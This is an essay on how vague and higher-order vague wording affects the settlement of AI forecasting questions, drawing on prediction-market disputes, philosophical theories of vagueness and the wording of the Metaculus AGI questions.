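# Higher-Order Vagueness in the Resolution Criteria of AI Forecasting Questions

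## How AI forecasting questions are written and settled

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with a probability, a date or a number. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling it. Many closely watched questions concern artificial intelligence, particularly the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work. "AGI" is too vague a term to settle a question, so question writers substitute something checkable, such as an exam score or a conversation that fools a panel of judges. This removes some of the vagueness, but some reappears in the wording of the new conditions.

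A case from outside AI shows the difficulty. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs), took bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. Kalshi's rules counted singing and dancing as a performance, but not just dancing in the background. Cardi B came on stage, danced, and appeared to mouth the lyrics, so Kalshi's provision mostly moved the argument from whether she performed to whether she sang. Both companies had the same broadcast footage. Shepstone reports in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* that Kalshi judged the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, $0.26 for each Yes contract and $0.74 for each No, while Polymarket paid Yes holders the full dollar.

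### From wording to settlement

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, says readers of a good question should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether the outcome fits the terms. "When will the United States collapse?" does not meet this standard, but a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 does. Replacing a vague term with conditions that people can check is called operationalization.

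Forecasting platforms have two practical reasons to insist on clear resolution criteria. They score forecasters, which requires a definite outcome, and they pool forecasts, which only makes sense if everybody is forecasting the same thing. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will mix answers to two questions. "AGI" can easily cause this problem, and Parallel Forecast, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, gives it as an example of a term with many meanings. The guide also lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about, so it is not enough for a question to be checkable.

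Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. In its question-writing rules, Metaculus advises writers to consider how the criteria will apply if something unexpected happens. Under the same rules, as of November 2024, moderators reject a question that would take staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work.

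Wording is harder to fix once forecasting has begun, because a change that helps later readers can hurt people who forecast on the old text. Metaculus staff may still clarify a question, and they consider this most appropriate when the question has not been open long, when its criteria conflict, or when the new detail fills a gap without changing the meaning much. Anyone who first complains about unclear criteria after the question has closed must meet a higher standard of evidence.

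A resolver settles a question by comparing its criteria with what happened. The resolver may be the question's author, platform staff, a named judge, a committee or a group of voters. Resolvers often have to weigh the letter of a question (what the criteria literally say) against its spirit (what the author wrote it to find out). *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, describes an example from Kalshi. A 2025 market on the size of the Oscars audience was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a number within minutes of the ceremony, with no warning that it was preliminary, and a higher, corrected one the next day. Kalshi followed the letter of the question and kept the first number, so traders who had bet on the true audience size lost.

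Longer criteria help, but they can still leave some cases unsettled. Under the rules of a market on whether Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would lose power, he counted as out if something "prevented" him "from fulfilling his duties", and the Astral Codex Ten column raises the question of whether half an hour in a stuck elevator would qualify. Philosophers use the term "open texture" for the possibility that an unforeseen case will leave a previously adequate definition without a clear verdict. Metaculus acknowledges that ruling out a failed question entirely would require criteria with directions for every possible outcome, which most questions, even very well-crafted ones, cannot provide.

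### Who settles questions

Only administrators resolve questions on Metaculus, and the competition rules leave the final decision to the company's sole discretion. For questions that might rank among the top one percent by impact, the platform uses a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to choose the resolution that best fits the criteria. A question can resolve as Yes or No, as a date or number, or as a value outside the available range. It can also close as "Ambiguous" if the state of the world is unclear, or as "Annulled" if the state of the world is clear but the question itself is unclear. Before Metaculus introduced "Annulled" in April 2023, "Ambiguous" covered both cases. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. In the broad sense, annulment means closing a question without giving it an answer, which includes both labels and the "N/A" used on other platforms.

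Manifold is a play-money site where anyone can open a market, and the person who opens it normally decides how it resolves. Manifold's guidelines give moderators surprisingly little power to overrule that decision. Moderators may correct a blatant misresolution, meaning one that everybody agrees is wrong. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but not change the resolution. If the criteria are unclear and the creator cannot be reached, three moderators must all agree on a reading, or the market resolves as N/A. Creators can also resolve a market to a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* advises resolving a market at 75%, instead of cancelling it, when the event three-quarters happened.

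On Polymarket, under the rules in force in November 2026, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and Polymarket accepts the proposal if nobody disputes it within two hours. A dispute triggers a second proposal. If someone disputes that as well, the decision goes to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, they can vote No, Yes, unknown (a 50-50 split), or too early to tell. Votes count in proportion to tokens, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of theirs to the winners, so each voter has a reason to guess what the others will do. Polymarket can publish "Additional context" on a market, and voters almost always follow it, though it is not allowed to change the question's fundamental intent. Only about 1.5% of markets reach a vote, by Shepstone's figures. On the separate American version of the site, Polymarket's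 own staff decide.

Each contract at Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, includes its own rules and names the source of the deciding information. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* describes settlement as applying the rules to that information. The company's markets team does this. An Outcome Review Committee drawn from the board can review hard cases, but traders cannot invoke it, because the contract terms leave the decision to hold a review to Kalshi's sole discretion. Kalshi can also settle a contract at the last traded price, as it did with Cardi B. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that in March 2026 Kalshi filed an amendment extending this to contracts whose main subject dies, with the committee free to set a fair value if necessary. Settling at the last traded price pays out according to what traders last believed,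 without determining whether the answer was Yes or No.

Long Bets, the smallest and slowest of the five, is the Long Now Foundation's register of public wagers, whose stakes go to charity. Odds are always even and there are no partial wins because, according to *The Rules of Long Bets*, a win-or-lose outcome helps force clarity into the terms. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, the bet is settled. Otherwise, the foundation adjudicates. The best-known AI wager on Long Bets, described in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, is for $20,000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges in conversation with it would fail to tell it from a person. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet that no machine would by then.

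### Borderline cases and vagueness

A one-day-old is a child, and nobody stops being a child from one day to the next. Applying that second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old is a child. This is the sorites paradox, and it arises with vague words, which are words that have borderline cases. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for somebody who knows all the relevant facts. A sixteen-year-old is a fair example for "child", because knowing the exact hour of birth would not settle whether the word applies.

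The condition about knowing the facts is important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother cannot tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index. If that settles the question, he was a borderline case only relative to one method of checking. If no possible inquiry could settle it, he is an absolute borderline case, and people start to suspect that the uncertainty comes from the concept rather than from their instruments.

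A precisification makes a vague term exact while respecting its clear cases. "Under eighteen" is a precisification of "child", and so is "under sixteen". Neither is what the word meant all along, and a speaker cannot make it so by intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore treats the choice between precisifications as a matter of simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with existing usage, not truth. Operationalizing "AGI" is similar but riskier, because the criteria may get a clear case wrong. If a plainly narrow program can reach the exam score they require, they are not a precisification of "AGI".

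Higher-order vagueness is the lack of a clear boundary between clear cases and borderline cases. Twilight, for example, is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. If it is real, it matters for forecasting platforms that let resolvers annul a question as well as settle it as Yes or No. Annulment gives unclear cases their own category, as twilight does, but a resolver may still face a case that is neither clearly a Yes nor clearly borderline enough to annul.

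### Four things people call ambiguity

Forecasters tend to call any question that is hard to settle "ambiguous". The word therefore covers four different defects, and a remedy for one does little to fix the others.

AI forecasting questions can contain vague terms. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had drawn 175 forecasters by October 2025, when their combined estimate was May 2029. "Long", "informed" and "adversarial" are all matters of degree. A conversation of several hours is long and a conversation of one minute is not, but there is no particular minute at which a conversation becomes long. Resolution criteria can set a number of minutes, but it is much less obvious what number would make a judge "informed" or a line of questioning "adversarial".

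A word with two meanings is a milder problem than a vague word. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare their answers. Its style control setting corrects the scores for things like length and formatting, which can change which model ranks first. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, a listing for a 2025 market, specifies that style control is on, while in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a listing for 2026, it is off. Both readings are exact, and the 2025 rules even break ties by alphabetical order. The author can fully solve the problem by saying which meaning applies, without giving the word a new meaning. A vague word has no ready-made exact meaning to pick.

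Sometimes a question is sound but the evidence needed to settle it is missing. Suppose a question depends on how many arithmetic operations a company used to train its largest model. The number exists, but if the company keeps it private, the resolver can't settle the question. A leak or a court filing could provide the answer, whereas no new evidence could settle an absolute borderline case. Metaculus now reserves the label "Ambiguous" for questions with missing evidence, but the label is less informative on old questions. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, about a contest in working out what pronouns refer to, was resolved as Ambiguous, and the label alone doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or the question was flawed.

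The last defect is a named source that no longer exists. Papers With Code, a website that many researchers used to look up the best results on AI benchmarks, shut down in July 2025, as Coursera notes. Any open question that relied on it lost its means of measurement, though the shutdown did not change what AI systems could do. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that such a question will resolve ambiguously unless it has fall-back criteria, and that the danger grows with the time horizon. Fall-back criteria vary a lot. If Chatbot Arena disappeared for good, the market in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* would resolve by some other source, while the 2026 score market in the Accrue listing would resolve No, however good the models had become. Metaculus administrators would by default look for a functional equivalent.

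Actual disputes often mix these defects. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then disagreed about whether a jacket he wore counted. A menswear writer quoted in the Astral Codex Ten column thought that it met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not see it as one. So "suit" had a double meaning, with a tailor's sense and an everyday sense. The everyday sense was also vague, so choosing it would still have left the token holders with a borderline case to vote on. Everyone had seen the photographs, so missing evidence was not the problem. The token holders switched sides several times before they settled on No.

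## Analysis: whether a stipulated definition removes borderline cases

Polymarket could have defined "suit" before Zelensky wore the jacket, for instance as a jacket and trousers of the same cloth. That definition would have settled many cases, but it would still have been unclear whether two fabrics from different dye lots count as the same cloth. Defining "same cloth" would have introduced further words, which might have borderline cases of their own. Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough definition eventually leaves no borderline cases, and about whether there is a sharp boundary between borderline cases and clear ones.

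Philosophers usually state the problem of higher-order vagueness with an operator, D, for "definitely". If p is "this outfit is a suit", then Dp is "this outfit is definitely a suit". A case is borderline when neither Dp nor D(not-p) holds. By the same test, an outfit is a borderline case of "definitely a suit" when neither DDp nor D(not-Dp) holds. If such outfits are possible, "suit" has second-order vagueness. Adding more Ds gives the higher orders.

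Philosophers propose higher orders of vagueness because the edge of a borderline zone looks no sharper than the boundary it replaced. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, asks whether removing one grain of sand could turn a definite heap into something that is not definitely a heap. If it could not, the sorites paradox starts again for "definite heap". Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, quotes Mark Sainsbury, a critic of the idea, on its appeal. He says a "last heartbeat of my definite childhood" seems as crazy as a last heartbeat of childhood. On the view Sainsbury describes, a vague word sorts things into three groups at the first order (child, borderline, adult), five at the second, nine at the third, and 2ⁿ + 1 at the nth.

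### An exam with a pass mark of 80

The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a model for calculating these orders. Mahoozi and Mormann (2016) present it in *Not Much Higher-Order Vagueness in Williamson's 'logic of clarity'* using a range of possible cases, a measure of the distance between them and a fixed margin. A sentence is definitely true in a case if it is true in every case within the margin.

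Suppose an exam has whole-number scores up to 100, "passes" is true of scores of 80 and above, and the margin is two points. A score of 81 passes, but not definitely, because 79 is within two points of it and fails. The lowest definite pass is 82. A score is definitely a definite pass only if every score within two points of it is a definite pass, so it must be at least 84. Each further "definitely" raises the minimum score by two points.

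| Number of Ds | Lowest score that passes | Highest score that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 79 |
| 1 | 82 | 77 |
| 2 | 84 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 59 |
| 11 | none | 57 |

The borderline scores are 78, 79, 80 and 81. Each added D increases the distance from the pass mark required for a verdict, so after ten Ds only a perfect score still qualifies as a pass, and after eleven no score does. The pass mark itself stays at 80 throughout, so a sharp boundary is compatible with many orders of vagueness.

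This arithmetic doesn't show that "suit" or "reliably" behaves in the same way. The result assumes that Dp can be true while DDp is false. This holds here because being within two points is not transitive: 80 is within two points of 82, and 82 is within two points of 84, but 80 is not within two points of 84. Bobzien, in *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, calls this kind of clarity "concealable", since something can be clear without it being clear that it is. If clarity were instead "self-revealing", any doubt about whether a case is clear would make it unclear, and the cut-off would stay at 82 however many Ds one added.

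Bobzien finds support for both notions in ordinary speech. "This is undoubtedly sterling silver" seems to contradict "it is doubtful whether this is undoubtedly sterling silver", which favours self-revealing clarity. But if it is unclear whether somebody is in the bedroom or the bathroom, they may well be in the bedroom. Likewise, if it is unclear whether a case is clear or unclear, it may well be clear, which favours the other notion.

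The fixed size of the margin also matters. *How vagueness could cut out at any order* describes Williamson's result that, in models where nearness is symmetrical, a sentence that is vague at the second order is vague at every order. Nearness is symmetrical when, if one case is within another's margin, the reverse is also true. The article lets the margin vary from case to case and constructs sentences whose vagueness stops at the second order, the third, or any other finite order. So somebody who accepts second-order vagueness need not accept vagueness at every order.

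Whether a shift of two points produces vagueness depends on what the shift represents. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson distinguishes two ways in which "Jack is bald" might have been false instead of true. Jack might have had more hair, or people might have used "bald" slightly differently, so that it did not apply to him with the same amount of hair. On Williamson's account, only differences in usage produce vagueness. If an exam result could easily have come out two points lower on another day, the uncertainty is about the candidate, and the word "passes" may be exact. *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge* (2020) argues that this kind of reasoning about buffer zones fails in science, where a quantitative measurement of experimental error controls the buffer zone.

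A stipulated definition can remove a word's borderline cases at every order. If the criteria define "passes" as "a published score of at least 80", how people ordinarily use "passes" no longer matters. The margin for the word falls to zero, and the threshold stays at 80 whether D is applied once, twice or ten times. Whether the whole question is exact still depends on its other words, such as those that specify which exam counts and who may sit it.

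### Vague defining words and an unclear edge

When people say that vagueness "comes back" after a definition, they may mean either of two things. One is that the definition introduces a new vague term. Suppose a question writer replaces "the system reliably passes" with "the system passes nine out of ten attempts at a well-designed test". "Nine out of ten" is exact, but some tests are neither clearly well designed nor clearly badly designed. This is first-order vagueness, because it would remain even if everyone could list exactly which tests were borderline. It also concerns the design of tests, whereas the original vagueness concerned how often a system succeeds. The writer can go on to define "well-designed" and may eventually reach words that nobody disputes.

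Higher-order vagueness, in the strict sense, is the lack of a clear line between tests that are clearly well designed and tests that are open to dispute. A question with just one vague word may have it, and a long list of vague words in the criteria is not evidence of it.

If a question can only resolve as Yes or No, first-order vagueness causes nearly all the problems. The resolver must put a borderline test on one side or the other, but never has to say which tests were borderline. If the rules also allow annulment, and reserve it for cases that are neither clearly Yes nor clearly No, the resolver must draw two lines at the edges of the borderline range, one between Yes and annulment and one between annulment and No. In the exam, such a rule would annul scores from 78 to 81. A score of 82 should resolve as Yes, but the resolver can't be certain of that, because 82 is not definitely a definite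 pass.

A stricter rule that let resolvers annul only definitely borderline cases would let them annul nothing in this exam. A score is definitely borderline only if every score within two points of it lies between 78 and 81. But 78 and 79 are within two points of 77, a definite fail, and 80 and 81 are within two points of 82, a definite pass, so none of the four borderline scores is definitely borderline. Mahoozi and Mormann obtain a tidier hierarchy by counting only definitely borderline cases as the boundary. They prove that repeating this operation more than twice adds nothing, so vagueness in Williamson's model stops at the second order. In the exam, however, that boundary is empty. With the usual definition of "borderline", the higher orders continue, with strange results. In one of Mahoozi and Mormann's examples, on a line of whole numbers, the fourth-order zone contains 0, 1, 3 and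 4 but not 2.

Some philosophers think that apparent higher-order vagueness is always first-order vagueness in some other phrase. Bobzien, in *In defense of true higher-order vagueness*, discusses Stewart Shapiro's version of this view. For Shapiro, a man is borderline bald if at least one competent speaker would judge him bald and at least one would judge him not bald. The number of hairs on his head is not vague, so if "borderline bald" is vague, the vagueness must come from "competent speaker". Bobzien replies that borderline bald men still fall on the scale from hairless to hairy, which is enough to allow borderline borderline cases between them and the clearly bald.

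Bobzien's reply seems right about "bald", but Shapiro's idea fits some resolution rules quite well. A rule to annul whenever reasonable readers disagree would be vague because "reasonable readers" is vague, but the platform can fix that by naming the readers. Manifold uses three moderators and resolves a question N/A if they fail to agree, so counting their answers settles whether a question belongs in that category. The criteria are still vague, and each moderator may struggle to apply them, but none has to work out where the borderline cases begin.

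### Rules for applying rules, and cases nobody foresaw

An older argument, found in Kant and later in Wittgenstein, seems to show that no definition can be complete. A rule is general, so somebody has to judge whether a particular case falls under it. If a second rule guides that judgement, it is general too, and needs a third. Either the rules go on forever or at some point a person applies one without being told how. A writer who defines "well-designed test" in resolution criteria has to use words that the resolver must then apply, and a glossary of those words has the same problem.

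The argument is sound, but it shows only that someone must eventually apply the criteria without a further rule, not that anyone will disagree about how to apply them. A clerk who compares a score of 91 with a pass mark of 80 also acts without a further rule, and there is nothing to dispute. The regress would produce a borderline case at every step only if each new definition contained words that were unclear for the case at hand, and often it doesn't.

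A definition can therefore shrink the disputed zone without abolishing it. In the exam example, a two-point margin leaves four disputed scores, whereas a ten-point margin would leave twenty, from 70 to 89. If the best AI system's score rose by ten points a year, it would spend about five months in the narrower zone and two years in the wider one. A question with a fixed deadline can be disputed only if the deadline falls while the score is in the zone, so narrowing the zone makes a dispute less likely. A regress of higher-order borderline cases would not undo that gain.

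Shrinking the borderline zone by stipulation can change the subject, though. If somebody cuts one head off a two-headed man, it is unclear whether they have decapitated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker could appear to settle this by stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but would then be talking about something that merely sounds like decapitation. Similarly, the writer of an AI question who stipulates a definition risks asking about something other than what they meant to ask about.

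Open texture is a harder problem. Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term in the 1945 paper "Verifiability", asked what we should say of an apparent cat that grew to a gigantic size, or of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and then gave off a new kind of radiation. "Gold" need not be vague now, since there may be no existing sample that chemists would hesitate to classify. But people have fixed its meaning only for the possibilities they thought of, and Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but never open texture.

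The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes such gaps to people leaving criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" could mean "same body" or "same memories", and past usage doesn't show which, because the two had always gone together. Similarly, a high score on a medical exam and the ability to learn medicine mostly go together in people, so examiners rarely had to say which they were testing for.

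It is much less obvious here that a longer definition shrinks the problem, because a writer can't count unimagined events the way one can count borderline exam scores. Each extra clause covers a possibility that somebody imagined, and may add new words with gaps of their own. The clause about something that "prevented" Khamenei "from fulfilling his duties" was presumably added to cover more ways of losing power, but it also created the problem of the stuck elevator.

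A default verdict helps more than another clause, as an example from Wright's *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* (2010) shows. Suppose we say that a certain chemical constitution and appearance are *necessary* for something to be a pearl, and that having these and growing naturally inside an oyster is *sufficient*. Artificial pearls meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the definition doesn't settle whether they are pearls. This gap has sharp edges, because in a row of real pearls, artificial pearls and plastic beads, there is an exact place where each group ends. The gap is therefore a result of incomplete drafting, not vagueness, and we can close it by adding that anything that doesn't meet the sufficient condition is not a pearl.

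A forecasting question can do the same by resolving as No unless the conditions for Yes are met. This default settles every unforeseen case that clearly fails those conditions, even if the result goes against the spirit of the question. It doesn't help when it's unclear whether an unforeseen case meets the conditions, as with the stuck elevator.

### Wright against the higher orders

Annulment resembles two thought experiments that philosophers have used to argue that vagueness cannot be eliminated. A platform that annuls unclear cases gives them a name, much as Michael Dummett imagined introducing a new word, "eminence", for things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely mountains. He predicted that there would then be things neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences, and so on without end. The platform also refuses to answer the unclear cases, which resembles Bertrand Russell's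 imagined ban on using any word in its doubtful cases. Russell thought it would be just as hard to say where the ban began.

Wright asks how Dummett and Russell could know this. Whether people would apply "eminence" consistently is partly a sociological question, and Wright suggests, "Why don't we try it out and see?" Platforms that allow annulment are in effect trying it. Wright adds that a new category changes its neighbours. A child with bins for red and blue bricks will put some purple ones in each, then take them out again when given a purple bin. If resolvers behave like the child, they will annul some cases they would otherwise have called Yes or No, along with those that were neither. This leaves three new categories with ordinary first-order vagueness between them.

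Wright does expect Dummett's word to fail, but for a different reason. To use it, people would first need to pick out the borderline cases, and Wright doesn't think "borderline" names a kind of thing in the way "purple" does. People faced with a borderline case only find that they can't form a stable opinion about whether it is a hill, which gives them no third concept to apply. We can still define borderline cases by people's reactions, as cases where opinions are weak and unstable. But "this is borderline" would then be a judgement about us, not about the land as "this is a hill" is, so it makes no sense to ask for a blurred line between the two. Manifold's rule of three moderators defines borderline cases by reactions in this way.

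Wright also argues formally, first in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent?* (1992), that higher-order vagueness brings back the sorites paradox. The steps of the argument are easiest to follow with exam scores.

1. If "definite pass" is vague, no score that is definitely a definite pass can sit right next to a score that is definitely not one. Treat this ban on a sharp edge as definitely true.
2. Add the rule that whatever follows from definite premises is itself definite.
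3. A score of 50 is definitely not a definite pass. Suppose that 51 is a definite pass. By the rule, it is definitely one, so there is a sharp edge between 50 and 51, which step 1 forbids. So 51 is not a definite pass, and by the rule again it definitely isn't.
4. Repeat for 52, 53 and so on. A perfect score turns out not to be a definite pass.

The derivation fails in the margin model because the rule in step 2 fails there: 82 is definitely a pass, but not definitely definitely a pass. Rejecting the rule is less plausible for Kojak, Wright's example of a man with no trace of hair under any magnification. Wright sees no point at which "definitely, definitely, definitely … Kojak is bald" would stop being true. In the exam, even for a perfect score, the corresponding claim becomes false at the eleventh "definitely". Wright then defines "absolutely" to mean "definitely, any number of times over",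 and shows that a similar paradox arises for that word. A defender of the higher orders can consistently reply that nothing is absolutely a pass or absolutely bald, but this is hard to accept about Kojak.

### Bobzien's answer

Bobzien thinks Wright and other critics have mixed up two uses of "borderline". In the first, the word names an intermediate class. Someone sorting colour patches into a blue box and a green box finds one in between and adds a third box for it, and can go on to add boxes between the boxes. In the second, calling a patch borderline means that one can't tell whether it is blue. Bobzien holds that the second use is the one relevant to the sorites paradox, and that the paradoxes of higher-order vagueness come from treating the inability to tell as if it were another intermediate class.

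Bobzien (2015) builds a theory on this second use in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*. On this theory, if a case is borderline, it is borderline whether it is borderline, and so on at every order, while a clear case is clearly clear at every order. In the exam, scores of 78 to 81 would be borderline at every order and scores of 82 and above would be clear at every order, so a perfect score always remains a clear case. Since we can never clearly tell that a case is borderline, it is never clear that a series contains any borderline cases. That removes Wright's first step, because nobody can treat the ban on a sharp edge as definitely true.

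Bobzien's theory does away with endless layers of borderline cases, but it still implies a sharp line between 81 and 82. That line seems significant, because it separates scores that are borderline at every order from scores that are clear at every order. Bobzien answers that nobody can tell where it is. Bolton argues that the theory fails to give a plausible or consistent picture of higher-order vagueness, and that any theory of vagueness should explain why there seem to be no significant sharp lines anywhere. That is difficult for a theory that divides scores into three sharply separated groups.

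Wright and Bobzien disagree, but for question writers it may matter more that both deny, as Williamson does, that there are clear borderline cases. If they are right, a rule to annul when a case is clearly borderline would require resolvers to recognise something that doesn't exist. A rule to annul when resolvers have looked at the evidence and still can't decide is workable on all three views, because resolvers can notice that they can't decide.

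According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a pupil has not mastered the suffix in "noonish" until they can recognise borderline cases. A teacher can apparently test for this, and it is hard to see how they could if no case were clearly borderline. Yet the entry also cites Diana Raffman's evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If people differ like this over colours, two competent resolvers could apply the same criteria to the same facts, and only one of them might find a borderline case and a reason to annul the question.

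### If the boundary is sharp but unknowable

Most people imagine the edge of a vague concept as blurred, like the edge of a shadow, a comparison from Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. Epistemicists, of whom Williamson is the best known, think instead that a heap begins at an exact number of grains and that we can't know the number. The margin model suits epistemicism but doesn't require it. Williamson (1999), in *On the structure of higher-order vagueness*, defines the higher orders in a way that is neutral between epistemicism and its rival, supervaluationism, which explains a word's vagueness by the many admissible ways of making the word precise.

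An epistemicist would say that Zelensky's jacket either made the outfit a suit or did not, and that the token holders could not find out which. *Can vagueness cut out at any order?* explains that, in this framework, we can hold every precise fact fixed, down to the number of hairs on Jack's head, and vary only the sharp interpretation of the words. If people had used "suit" very slightly differently, its boundary would have been somewhere else, and no speaker would have noticed the change. Someone who correctly calls an outfit near the boundary a suit is therefore right by luck, which does not count as knowing on Williamson's theory of knowledge.

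Epistemicism changes what annulment means. For an epistemicist, the questions Metaculus labels "Ambiguous" and "Annulled" all have answers, but we don't know them. New documents could reveal the answer to an "Ambiguous" question but not to an "Annulled" one. An epistemicist would also have to justify Manifold's 75% payout differently, as a degree of confidence that the event happened.

None of this entitles a resolver to pick a side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anyone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that they don't know it is seaworthy, and can't go on believing that it is. Still, people can be too quick to declare a case borderline. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins can seem to have no answer. A resolver who assumes that a disputed criterion has no answer may stop looking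 too early, and epistemicism at least gives a reason to check.

On this view, an exact definition helps by changing the question. "A jacket and trousers of the same cloth" sets a boundary that people can identify, but it is very unlikely to match the existing boundary of "suit" exactly. The change does no harm if it is made before anybody has placed a bet. If Polymarket had issued the definition after the photographs came out, it would almost certainly have been paying traders on a different question from the one they had bet on.

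## The wording of AGI questions, from exam scores to robot assembly

The forecast dates people quote for AGI often come from one of two Metaculus questions, which are regularly brought up in debates about the pace of AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Each question defines its AI system by a list of four tests. A stipulated definition like this could in principle leave no borderline cases, but both lists mix exact numbers with vague words like "robust" and "satisfactorily".

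### The two texts

The older question, usually called the weak AGI question, comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and opened on 18 January 2020. In the wording that Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) carried in 2023, a single "unified" system has to be able to:

- pass a Turing test "reliably", at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
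- score 90% or more on a "robust" version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game, from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

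The preamble describes all this as easy for a typical college-educated person, but three in four students who take the SAT score below the required mark.

The strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), opened on 23 August 2020. Its tests need only be possible for "at least some humans". The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it. It must have the robotic ability to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS set on its first attempt at each.

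Somebody must have rewritten at least part of this list after forecasting began, because Hendrycks and colleagues published the exam questions in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, and the Ferrari kit is described as "circa-2021". There has been at least one more change, to the exam clause. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, has an older version that requires at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average. The 75% minimum is missing from the text that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would meet the newer wording and fail the older one. Manifold's traders were also promised that the market would resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus, which now conflicts with the market's own text.

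The 75% minimum was not vague. Exact figures keep borderline cases out of a question, but people can still edit the question.

### Figures and the words around them

The wording of the two questions falls into four kinds.

| Kind of wording | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90%; 75th percentile; fewer than ten SAT exams; 24 rooms; 100 hours | two hours; 1:8 scale; 90% on average; 90% of first answers; one demonstration |
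| Appeals to similarity | "of the type that would win"; "comparable data set"; "arguably distinct"; "the equivalent of" 100 hours | "the equivalent of" the Ferrari; "sufficiently similar" (twice) |
| Quality words | "reliably"; "robust"; "credible" | "reliably"; "interesting and difficult"; "well-designed"; "appropriate"; "satisfactorily"; "credible" |
| Explicit discretion | a vote by the author and two experts | "to the estimation of Metaculus Admins"; a vote by the author and two experts |

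A criterion with an exact number is still vague if the words attached to the number are vague. Applying the limit "the equivalent of less than 100 hours" requires a rule for converting one kind of play into another. Whether a system scores 90% on a "comparable data set" depends on which datasets count as comparable.

The Loebner contest no longer runs, so a clause that required the actual prize could never be met. The phrase "of the type" lets a similar contest satisfy the clause, but it invites disagreement about which contests are similar enough. Deleting such phrases to remove vagueness makes it more likely that the question will lose its source and be annulled.

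Quality words cause less trouble when another sentence overrides them. In the strong question, the system must "reliably" pass its Turing test, which suggests that it must succeed often, but the text then accepts a single demonstration. Under a literal reading, one pass in twenty attempts would be enough, so the vagueness of "reliably" is gone, but the word has almost no effect. The weak question doesn't say that one demonstration is enough, so a system that passes seven times out of ten might be a borderline case.

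The weak question allows any amount of training on other mathematics problems as long as they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams". Practice problems from a prep book may be a borderline case of "distinct", but if there is a respectable argument on each side, they are *arguably* distinct and so allowed. The word "arguably" therefore favours the developer in borderline cases. It also moves the line to the boundary between problems whose status is open to argument and problems that are plainly not distinct. Any vagueness about where that boundary lies is higher-order vagueness in the strict sense, and this is a rare case where it could affect a resolution even without annulment.

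Explicit discretion, unlike the other three, makes someone's judgment the standard. The strong question's Turing test must be well designed "to the estimation of Metaculus Admins". Forecasters therefore don't need a theory of test design, but they do need to guess what a few people will think of a test nobody has run yet. The phrase covers only the Turing test. For the rest of the question, the copy on Manifold provides a committee of the author and two AI experts whom the author chooses "in good faith". Three people voting Yes or No can't tie, so the committee will always produce an answer.

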